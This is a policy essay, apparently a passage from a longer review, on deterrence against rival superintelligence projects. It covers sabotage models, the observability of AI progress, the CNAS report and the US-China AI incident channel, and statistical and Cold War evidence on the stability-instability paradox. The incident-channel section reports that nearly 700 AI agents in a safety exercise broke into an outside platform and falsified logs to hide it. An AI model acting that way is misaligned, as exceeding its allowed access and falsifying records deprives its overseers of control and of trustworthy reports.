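The model leaves out any damage an attack does beyond stopping the project. Suppose the attack also destroys equipment worth 100 to the builder, whether or not the project survives. If sabotage works 80% of the time, the builder can expect to gain 80 by continuing and to lose 100, so it should stop even if there is no danger of war. Rehman and his colleagues in effect assume that this extra damage is small. That is probably right for a corrupted training run. It would be wrong for a missile strike that destroyed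 a large data centre, but such a strike is also much more likely to start a war. Sabotage that is less likely to start a war therefore tends to be a weaker deterrent.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a builder that refuses to stop. The builder would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. If rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous methods, especially an intelligence recursion, it might choose safer ones. And if it ignored every warning and hardened its sites, other states would know its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". These claims about slowing a race are reasonable, but the weaker threats depend on those next steps, which are higher on the escalation ladder, where the danger of war is greater.

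Remote siting has the same difficulty. If an attack would kill almost nobody, the victim is less likely to go to war over it. This makes the rival's threat to attack more believable, but it also gives the builder less to fear. In the model, remote siting helps only if sabotage is reliable, or harmful enough to deter the builder without any danger of war. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney recommends remote siting to people who prefer MAIM to an American race to superintelligence. He also advises them not to seek the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see more and cyberattacks work better. Remote siting makes more sense with this second recommendation than alone, because weaker security raises the chance that sabotage succeeds.

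But if the stability-instability paradox is right, a government that could disable a remote data centre at little risk might do so to slow an ordinary competitor, not only to stop a superintelligence project. Much then depends on whether rivals can tell the two kinds of project apart.

### Seeing the project in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can reliably tell how far a rival's AI project has advanced. He points out that easily counted things such as chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were using, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and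 from many laboratories at once. A state might also spread false information to make its project look less advanced than it is.

A government could therefore miss a real attempt to build superintelligence, or mistake a harmless project for one. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, concludes that China is surging ahead, and starts carrying out its plans for sabotage.

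False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is making a bid for superintelligence. Suppose also that the intelligence services would detect 90% of real bids and raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. The chance of a correct alarm in a given year is then 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5%, so about two alarms in three would be false. These figures are invented too, but the same problem arises whenever the thing to detect is rare.

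Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side reasons that it will be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, so it should attack first. That danger would differ from the stability-instability paradox and be closer to the problem of the American bombers on crowded airfields in the 1950s. The comparison is imperfect because a surprise attack on the bombers would have destroyed the weapons that could hit back, while an attack on a data centre leaves the rival's missiles and most of its hackers untouched. Attacking first therefore gives little protection unless the AI system is itself the weapon.

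Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could cause a war, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Another critic, David Abecassis, argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. They add that if it proved too fast, inspections would let governments choose an earlier development as the red line that triggers sabotage.

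They also don't think a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by bringing down the US power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russia, which does not know what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but is probably more careful because of that uncertainty.

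This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM lacks exact thresholds. It is less helpful against false alarms, since a vague red line is easier for the builder to cross by accident. The reply about inspections supports the case that governments should build MAIM, but it does little to show that MAIM already describes how they would behave, because the inspections don't exist yet.

### Delay or prevention

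Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and consider whether each holds for AI. They think four are missing: a clear red line, a visible attack, reliable attribution, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether a state could still retaliate after being attacked, whether its attack would succeed, and whether it could keep control of the weapon.

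Hendrycks and Khoja object that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the project is finished, or on attribution, because sabotage can stop a project no matter who carries it out. They are right that anonymous sabotage can *stop* a project. But the ladder of warnings works only if the builder knows who is giving them. Otherwise, the builder doesn't know whose red line it crossed or with whom to negotiate, and it may retaliate against the wrong state.

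The doubt that sabotage would succeed is harder to dismiss. Wildeford and Delaney note that cyberattacks alone may not stop AI development, and that a company can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. A determined government could spread the work over many sites or put it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take so much time and effort that the builder would become less competitive. They also want MAIM only to delay a dangerous project for some years, until governments could agree on something more stable, which is less than its critics sometimes assume.

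Delaying a rival's project by even a few years might require many attacks. If each successful attack delayed it by six months, a three-year delay would take six. If each attack carried a 1% chance of war, six would carry an almost 6% chance of at least one war. A single six-month delay could still matter a great deal to a government about that far behind, but it would be using the time to catch up rather than exercising the mutual restraint that MAIM is meant to produce.

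Theft might serve China better than sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, which would keep it competitive. A reader defending MAIM replied under their essay that stealing a model is arguably a form of sabotage, because it also reduces the gap. But theft destroys nothing, so it gives the victim less reason to strike back.

Researchers at RAND have proposed making sabotage less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. They think much of the danger comes from the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*,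 also prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

In the model above, resilience lowers the chance that sabotage succeeds, so a rival has less reason to try it. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading project or stealing its models. How a rival reacts to resilience probably depends on what it expects superintelligence to do. If its leaders expect wealth and a moderate military advantage, they can tolerate a well-protected project.

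### Whether a government would dare

Strategists also disagree about whether a government would carry out a threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney argue that other threats could deter it. They interpret the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review to mean that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide to accept the risk of American superintelligence rather than risk nuclear war.

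Hendrycks and Khoja use almost the same American warning to show that vague threats can deter. But if that warning has kept rivals from attacking the power grid, it should also discourage them from a destructive cyberattack on a leading AI project, especially if the project depends on the grid. Their example supports the general theory of deterrence but weakens the case for MAIM.

Very high stakes could weaken deterrence further. Suppose both governments valued superintelligence at 100,000 and put the loss from a nuclear war at 10,000, and sabotage had an 80% chance of success. The builder would continue even if it knew that war would follow, because a 20% chance of keeping superintelligence would be worth 20,000, twice the loss from war. The rival would attack for the same reason. Few leaders would reason like this about their own cities, but if war were less likely, a smaller exaggeration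 of superintelligence's value would have the same effect.

Delaney quantifies the whole argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He asks whether three things would happen in turn.

| Premise | Delaney's probability | Main reason to believe it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research | Even superintelligence may struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence |
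| If so, China attacks and delays US AI development by at least six months | 60% | China would not trust American promises to respect its sovereignty | China would fear escalation, and might hope to catch up quickly |
| If both happen, the United States backs down | 60% | Americans care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominance | The United States might carry on at protected sites, or take the threat for a bluff |

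Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. Lowering each probability by ten percentage points would reduce the overall figure to 15%, and raising each by ten would increase it to 39%. The numbers are Delaney's own judgement, and he warns that the last two affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

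Delaney's second premise covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, and he thinks the more severe acts are much less likely. He regards cyberattacks between states as already normal, but strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects as far outside what governments consider acceptable. He also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attempt sabotage, because it can't compete in AI by other means. Russia has the largest nuclear stockpile and few AI projects to lose to retaliation, so if the paradox does make sabotage more tempting, the effect might be strongest for Russia.

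### The CNAS report and its headlines

Most of this debate took place among people who work on AI. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, brought it closer to ordinary defence policy with *Superpowers and AGI*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with close ties to government, published the paper. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and asks what the United States and China would do.

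He is more cautious about the benefits of building AGI than "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM. He argues that a country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power by applying it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and that this might sometimes fail. He still thinks the race could increase the risk of military conflict.

Stokes writes that a country that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He adds that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news article from Dir.bg, his reason is that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal practice below the threshold of war. He calls bombing a data centre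 the most dangerous option and says it would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

His recommendations are more modest. He says the United States should hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It should also track the inputs to AGI, prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and set up diplomatic channels with China where AGI is on the agenda. Such an exercise could just as well persuade officials that an attack would be a mistake.

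Press coverage made the report sound more aggressive than it was. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* turned "could" into "should". Its summary said cyberattacks "wouldn't result in full-scale retaliation", but Stokes wrote only that they might not. It also presented him as believing AGI is inevitable, a judgement he explicitly avoids. The headlines had some basis, since he does discuss strikes as an option. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an opinion piece in a Chinese state-run newspaper, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The piece is weak evidence of how China would respond to a strike, but it shows how easily one think tank's scenario can be taken as a sign of hostile intent.

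Stokes's point about cyberattacks is the closest any of these strategists comes to the idea of a cap on escalation, but it relies on custom. States may tolerate cyberattacks because these have usually done modest damage, and they might not tolerate one that deprived them of their most important technology.

### Three positions on the cap

The arguments can be grouped by what they imply about the paradox, though several writers take different views of different acts. One view is that the cap on escalation makes sabotage usable. Stokes tentatively holds this view about cyberattacks, and MAIM depends on it for the lower steps of its escalation ladder. If it is right, we should find cases in which nuclear-armed states damaged projects their rivals cared about and the rivals responded with restraint.

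Another view is that the cap fails because the stakes are too high. Wildeford and Delaney suggest this when they say China might have to risk nuclear war to stop an American project. Rehman and his colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack and then to escalation. If this view is right, we should expect to find that governments considered attacking a rival's most important projects and decided against it, or came close to war when they went ahead.

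Sabotage may also be too weak to deter a rival, as Abecassis and the RAND commentary argue, or to stop its project, as Wildeford and Delaney argue. If they are right, the paradox might hold in principle but matter little for AI, because any attack a government could safely make would gain it only a short delay.

The first two views contradict each other less than they seem to, because a victim might tolerate a hidden fault in one training run but retaliate against a missile strike on its national AI programme. The view that sabotage achieves too little is the most likely to become outdated, because it depends on how concentrated AI infrastructure is and how well companies protect it, and both can change within a few years.

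### The incident channel

The United States and China have started on a small part of the MAIM proposal. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange. The White House promised it "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026".

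According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and China were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. On 17 November the talks were still due, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is not publicly clear whether the talks have since taken place.

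The planned US-China AI incident channel is mainly for accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an outside AI platform, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If agents like these got into a Chinese data centre, China could easily mistake the accident for American sabotage, and a quick warning through the channel might prevent a reprisal.

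A warning would help only if China believed it. An American government that had sabotaged the data centre would have a strong motive to send the same message and blame a runaway agent. To overcome that suspicion, each side would have to share technical evidence, which could reveal how its systems work. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well the two governments protected sensitive information.

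## Statistical studies of nuclear-armed states and limited conflict

Political scientists have tested the stability-instability paradox against records of past disputes. If the theory is right, two nuclear-armed rivals should fight fewer wars but have more smaller clashes than they otherwise would. The statistical results differ, mostly because the studies compare these rivals with different sets of other states.

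### How the studies count conflict

Each observation in these studies is a pair of states in a single year, such as the United States and China in 1995. Researchers usually take their conflict data from the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which covers threats, displays and uses of force between governments as well as wars. The dataset rates hostility on a five-point scale and sorts battle deaths into ranges, the highest being 1,000 or more. Researchers then use a regression to estimate whether nuclear-armed pairs have more disputes than other pairs, after controlling for factors such as distance, trade and alliances.

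Researchers also have to decide which states in a dispute actually opposed each other. If two states face three others, a program that pairs every state on one side with every state on the other will produce six pairs, even if some of those states never confronted each other. Maoz, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version*, showed that machine-generated pairs differ significantly from the pairs that were really in dispute.

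*No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) covers 167 countries from 1954 to 2010. Its data include 566,221 pair-years, each representing two countries in one year, and 99.5% of these had no dispute. Bailo and Goldsmith gave each pair-year a conflict score, which is zero if there was no dispute and rises with hostility and deaths. The highest score for India and Pakistan after both had nuclear weapons was 5.92.

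| Pairs of states | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 21 | 3.54 |
| United States and China | 47 | 1.09 |
| United States and Soviet Union/Russia | 57 | 1.00 |
| United States and Pakistan | 21 | 0.93 |
| Soviet Union/Russia and China | 47 | 0.80 |
| All 44 nuclear-armed pairs | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| All 1,627 pairs with one nuclear-armed state | 51,484 | 0.04 |
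| All 13,813 pairs with no nuclear weapons | 513,622 | 0.01 |

The average score for nuclear-armed pairs is about 25 times the average for pairs with no nuclear weapons, but the five pairs named in the table account for about 86% of all the conflict among the 44 nuclear-armed pairs. This share is calculated by multiplying each pair's score by its number of years. India and Pakistan account for more than a quarter of this conflict, with under 2% of the pair-years. Twenty-five of the pairs, including France and the United Kingdom, had no disputes.

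Some of these pairs were not mutually vulnerable either. Pakistan had no missile that could reach the United States, and China had none that could reach the American mainland until about 1980, sixteen years after its first nuclear test. The paradox should have been weak or absent in such cases, but a study that records only which states have nuclear weapons can't distinguish them from cases of mutual vulnerability.

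### The 2009 finding and its reanalysis

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared all pairs of states and found support for both halves of the paradox. When both states had nuclear weapons, war was far less likely but low-level conflict was more likely. When only one had them, both disputes and wars were more likely. Rauchhaus concluded that nuclear weapons promote strategic stability but also "allow for more risk-taking in lower intensity disputes".

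Bell and Miller (2015) reanalysed the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* and found that nuclear-armed pairs of states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and not significantly more or less prone to low-level conflict. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Bell and Miller (2013) had already rerun the original data and code, reproduced the published results, and found that a computational error had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million.

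A ratio that large is suspect. The regression estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of war. If a group of pairs has no wars at all, the best-fitting multiplier is zero, and the software moves its estimate towards zero until a stopping rule ends the process. The reported number then depends on that rule and provides almost no information about deterrence.

Nuclear-armed pairs have fought either no wars or one, depending on how researchers classify the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. Bailo and Goldsmith note that it passed the usual threshold for a war, 1,000 battle deaths. If nuclear-armed pairs behaved like the average pair, about 0.5% of their 1,115 pair-years, or between five and six, would contain a dispute of any kind. If one in ten of those disputes were a war (a proportion invented for illustration), we would expect roughly 0.6 wars in the whole period.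 Even if nuclear weapons deterred nothing, the chance of seeing no wars would then be better than even. Counting Kargil raises the total to one, which would make nuclear-armed pairs look more warlike than average, and a conclusion that depends on how one conflict is classified can't be very secure.

There is more data on the paradox's claim about low-level conflict. Bell and Miller's important change here was to account for how often each pair of states had fought before both had nuclear weapons. Governments often build these weapons because they have a dangerous rival, and that rivalry would produce clashes anyway. If two states have a dispute in 20% of years both before and after they get the bomb, a study that compares them with the average pair, at 0.5%, will show that they are 40 times as prone to conflict and may wrongly attribute the difference to nuclear weapons. Once Bell and Miller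 allowed for earlier conflict, they found little evidence of the paradox.

Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one of the two states had nuclear weapons. They think states expand their interests once they have the weapons, and so get into disputes with countries they had not fought before. In their view, this fits the evidence better than the idea that a nuclear-armed state uses its weapons as a shield while it attacks others. If they are right, we can infer little from this effect about the United States and China, which have been rivals for decades and already have interests almost everywhere.

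Bell and Miller did not detect an effect, but this doesn't show that the effect is zero. There are so few nuclear-armed rivals that a regression might fail to detect a moderate increase in small clashes caused by nuclear weapons. The correction for past conflict also works badly for the United States and the Soviet Union, the pair that inspired the theory. The United States had nuclear weapons from 1945, before the Cold War was fully under way, so there is no earlier period of the same rivalry to use as a baseline.

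### Constructing a non-nuclear India and Pakistan

Bailo and Goldsmith think Bell and Miller's correction of Rauchhaus's study leaves a larger problem unsolved. Both studies include pairs like Tanzania and Turkey, which were never likely to fight or to build nuclear weapons. Including them makes non-nuclear pairs look more peaceful than real rivals would be without nuclear weapons. The right comparison for nuclear-armed India and Pakistan is the same two states without the bomb, which no one can observe.

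The study uses a method called synthetic control. It starts with a pool of other pairs of rivals that had fought about as often as India and Pakistan before 1990, the year it gives for Pakistan's acquisition of nuclear weapons. A program then finds the weighted mixture of those pairs that best matches India and Pakistan's conflict record up to that year. After 1990, the mixture serves as an estimate of what would have happened without nuclear weapons on both sides. The mixture is 56.5% Egypt and Israel, 32.4% Greece and Turkey, 10.6% Nicaragua and Costa Rica, and a very small share of Chile and Argentina.

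The real India and Pakistan became clearly more violent after 1990 and the synthetic pair did not, as the paradox predicts. But there are reasons to be careful with this result:

- The conflict scale treats every war with 1,000 or more deaths alike, so Kargil gets the same score for deaths as the wars of 1965 and 1971, which killed more people. Bailo and Goldsmith also average the scores over five years. The earlier wars followed quiet years and Kargil followed tense ones, so the average is higher around 1999. The increase after 1990 therefore reflects more frequent conflict, and it doesn't mean that more people died.
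- More than half of the synthetic pair is Egypt and Israel, which signed a peace treaty in 1979. Israel also had nuclear weapons, so this is not strictly a world without them. Bailo and Goldsmith allowed pairs with one nuclear-armed state because they matched the earlier record better.
- Scholars chose to study India and Pakistan because the two countries seemed to fit the theory. Finding that they fit it again is weaker support than finding the same thing in a pair nobody had picked for that reason.

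Bailo and Goldsmith tested two other pairs. By their dating, China and India were both nuclear-armed by 1988, and conflict between them afterwards stayed near zero, close to the synthetic estimate. Conflict between North Korea and the United States was lower than the estimate after 2006, but that test covers only four years. The choice of pair can also hide an attack. In 2010 a South Korean warship, the *Cheonan*, sank, killing 46 crew, almost certainly because a North Korean submarine attacked it. All the dead were South Korean, so they don't count as deaths in the conflict between North Korea and the United States.

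So one pair in three fits the general theory. Bailo and Goldsmith also used Powell's model, in which a challenger weighs local military gains against nuclear risk, to predict where the paradox should appear. They expected more conflict where one state is weaker but cares more about the dispute. Pakistan is weaker than India and cares more about Kashmir, and that pair fits the prediction. North Korea and the United States should also have fit it but did not.

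Their scheme gives no clear prediction for a dangerous AI rivalry. If two states have fairly equal conventional forces and both care greatly about what is at stake, it predicts the same amount of conventional conflict as without nuclear weapons, or less. If their forces are unequal, it predicts the same amount or more. They did not test either prediction, and sabotage might not follow the same pattern as conventional conflict.

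### Comparing nuclear-armed states with each other

Another way to avoid comparisons with Tanzania and Turkey is to study only nuclear-armed states. *Nuclear weapons, existential threats, and the stability-instability paradox* (Early and Asal 2018) does this for pairs of such states between 1950 and 2001. Early and Asal point out that nuclear-armed states differ greatly in their ability to threaten another state's existence, and that a yes-or-no record of who has the bomb misses this difference. They used what they call the Nuclear Annihilation Threat Index to measure how far each state in a pair could threaten the other's existence.

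They found that a state able to threaten another's existence was more willing to use force against it, but was not protected from attack itself. The emboldening effect was particularly strong under the conditions in which the paradox should operate. This is the best statistical support for the paradox in direct uses of force, because the measure is closer to mutual vulnerability than possession of nuclear weapons alone. But for most of that period, the states with the greatest power to destroy others were the United States and the Soviet Union, which also had the largest navies, the most bases abroad and the most reasons to use force. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of their warheads from that of being superpowers.

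Kroenig and Trager took a similar approach in the unpublished draft that contains their model. They built a dataset on the stability of the nuclear balance between nuclear-armed states and used it to examine how that stability affected conflict. Because there are so few nuclear rivalries, a small number of disputes could decide the result of any such test.

In the most recent test, *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026), Atwell and Logan argue that earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict. They added a measure of it and found that nuclear-armed pairs were significantly more likely to engage in it. This measure fits the Cold War much better than a count of border clashes does, because the United States and the Soviet Union fought mostly through proxies.

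A podcast on the study, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, lists proxy warfare, security assistance, covert action and cyber operations as forms of indirect conflict. Sabotage of an AI project would belong with the last two. Arming a rival's opponents in a third country leaves the rival's own territory untouched, while sabotage does damage inside the rival's borders or to something it owns, even if the saboteur conceals who is responsible. A government that tolerates a proxy war might therefore not tolerate sabotage, which may matter for escalation. The finding also doesn't remove the superpower problem, because states with global interests have more opportunities to support a proxy.

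Together, these studies support the paradox more strongly for indirect conflict than for direct clashes. None measures sabotage of a rival's technology separately.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes are closer to what an AI rival might attempt. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied them in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), which covers 1941 to 2000 and includes attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. They found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, when they had fought violently with the country building the weapons before, when that country was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. States that felt threatened enough were willing to accept serious consequences.

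In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear-armed states showed restraint in using violence. Having nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred, but states with a nuclear weapons programme were more prone to them. An AI project that rivals fear but that does not yet protect its owner might also leave that owner more prone to crises.

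The targets, though, have nearly all been states without nuclear weapons. Allied forces attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway during the Second World War. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr later in the decade, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in 2026, and Iran had no nuclear weapon either time. The exception is Israel, which already had nuclear weapons when Iraq fired missiles towards its nuclear site at Dimona in 1991. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its missiles missed the site.

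No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have bombed the nuclear programme of another, although American and Soviet officials both considered strikes on China's. The obvious explanation is that nuclear weapons deter such attacks, and another is that there is less to prevent once a rival has the bomb. An attack on a nuclear-armed rival's AI project would target an unfinished capability in a state that can already retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the recorded strikes on nuclear programmes include no such case.

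The hydrogen bomb is the closest precedent for a nuclear-armed state developing superintelligence. The Soviet Union and China each developed hydrogen bombs after they already had simpler nuclear weapons, and although their rivals had good reason to fear this, nobody bombed either project. This suggests that a frightening new capability is not enough to make one nuclear-armed state openly attack another. But two cases can't establish a rule, and in neither did a rival expect the new weapon to bring lasting domination, as some governments might expect of superintelligence.

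### Cyber incidents between rivals

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness compiled the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Data, which records publicly known cyber incidents between rival states. In the first version, which covered 2001 to 2011, only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals had engaged in cyber conflict. Most incidents were limited in scale, and Valeriano and Maness concluded that rivals were showing restraint. Later work with the data has similarly found that most incidents draw no known response in kind, and that when victims do respond, their response is seldom much more severe than the original incident.

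The data include incidents between nuclear-armed rivals, such as the United States and China, the United States and Russia, and India and Pakistan. None of these incidents led to a war. This gives more reason to hope that sabotage would stay limited than anything in the studies of conventional disputes.

The record of cyber conflict between nuclear-armed rivals is weaker evidence than the number of incidents suggests. Rivals without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their cyber conflicts limited too, so nuclear weapons can't be the only reason for the restraint. Attackers also choose operations that they expect the victim to tolerate. Hundreds of thefts and brief disruptions have drawn no violent reply, but that doesn't show how a government would react if a rival wrecked the project it considered most important.

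### Operations missing from the data

All these datasets rely on public information. A border clash between two armies is hard to hide, but successful sabotage may look like a faulty component, and a victim that recognises it may choose not to disclose it. The datasets could therefore miss the behaviour that the paradox predicts.

In a hypothetical example, two rivals without nuclear weapons would have 10 open clashes and 2 covert attacks in a decade. With nuclear weapons, they become more cautious about open fighting and have only 6 clashes, but they carry out 12 covert attacks, so total conflict rises from 12 incidents to 18. A researcher who can see only the clashes will record a fall and conclude that nuclear weapons calmed the rivalry. Atwell and Logan's result appeared only once they counted indirect conflict, which suggests that real studies can face this problem.

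Secrecy can also distort the record of retaliation. If a government answers a hidden attack with another hidden attack, both are missing from the record and the victim seems to have done nothing. If the exchange escalates, it becomes public. The record could therefore contain too many operations that escalated or too few replies, and researchers cannot tell from the data which error is larger. Opened archives have filled some of the Cold War gaps, including cases in which American and Soviet forces fought each other and both governments kept quiet about it.

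## Cold War clashes, covert combat and strikes not made

### The secret air war over Korea

American and Soviet pilots fought each other over Korea for about two years in the early 1950s, while both governments denied it. Both states had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union having tested its first in August 1949, less than a year before the war began. Researchers learned the Soviet side in the early 1990s from former pilots and newly opened archives. American intelligence files released later showed that US officials had known about the Soviet role at the time. According to Arbitter's (2020) *Book Review* of *Secret Wars*, a 2018 study by the political scientist Austin Carson, those officials "actively sought to keep the Soviet intervention secret".

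Soviet pilots flew 75% of all fighter missions in support of North Korea, according to Korean War Educator, a website whose figures are less reliable than archival research. An American reporter confirmed their presence in 1951, but Washington and Moscow still denied it. The official history of the US Air Force in Korea contains little about the episode, as a bystander noted in American Heritage's *Attack The Sabres* (2025).

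Stalin insisted on deniability even though, as Lawfare's review of Carson's book points out, he had good reason to assume that the United States would detect his pilots. Carson argues that both governments wanted to control escalation. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, secrecy kept hawks at home from demanding a stronger response and signaled to the rival that the intervention would remain limited. If President Truman had announced that Soviet pilots were shooting down Americans, he would have come under pressure to attack the Soviet Union in return, and he would have looked weak if he refused.

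A government that discovered sabotage of an AI project might keep quiet for the same reason, but this would be harder than in Korea, where the armed forces held most of the information. A large American data centre belongs to a company with customers, employees and investors, who would notice a long failure and ask about it. The Chinese government has more control over what its companies disclose, so it could probably keep such a secret more easily. Shared silence also requires each side to know what the other has done, as both did in Korea, so it isn't possible if the victim can't identify the saboteur.

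The Korean War is better evidence that a fight can stay limited than that nuclear weapons tempt states to start one. The Soviet Union had few bombs and no dependable way to deliver them to American cities, so the two countries were not yet mutually vulnerable. Stalin also went to considerable trouble to hide his pilots, which suggests that he was not confident the war would stay limited.

### American plans against China's bomb

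In the early 1960s, the United States considered a preventive attack on China's unfinished nuclear weapons programme. The National Security Archive (2001), which publishes declassified records, reported that President Kennedy and his advisers had discussed both bombing and covert paramilitary operations. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes these deliberations. According to one adviser, Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the decade. Another official remembered him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the facilities.

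In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options included sabotage by agents from Taiwan, a naval blockade, conventional air attacks and even a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called open military force "unrealistic". China might sign a treaty and then ignore it, and if the United States acted alone, it would risk retaliation and escalation. He thought Soviet cooperation could change that.

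In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest and predicted that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained".

In September the Americans turned to Taiwan. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, a nuclear site deep inside China, without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that the CIA had organised in 1961. The CIA and Taiwan nevertheless agreed to set up a group to study raids. By December the Joint Chiefs had also finished a plan for conventional bombing. It required so many sorties that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack on the same sites.

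In April 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, became the first civilian official to examine the use of force in detail. He considered four methods.

| Method | Main difficulty, according to Robert Johnson |
|---|---|
| American air attack with conventional weapons | It would take too many sorties to destroy the targets completely |
| Air attack by Taiwan | Taiwan lacked the means, and the United States could not convincingly hide its help |
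| Ground attack by agents inside China | The United States had no such agents |
| Sabotage teams dropped from the air by Taiwan | A 100-man team could do great damage but could not destroy a facility completely |

Even a successful attack would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack. Johnson did see advantages, especially that India and Japan would have less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. He preferred to keep covert action in reserve in case China openly attacked another country.

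American analysts also wrongly assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. Baotou processed uranium, and a plant at Lanzhou enriched it. Robert Johnson thought that China might never finish the Lanzhou plant, but the plant had produced weapons-grade uranium by mid-January 1964. A raid on Baotou that spring would have risked war without damaging the plant that enriched the uranium for China's first test, on 16 October. A government could similarly misidentify the decisive site in a rival's AI programme.

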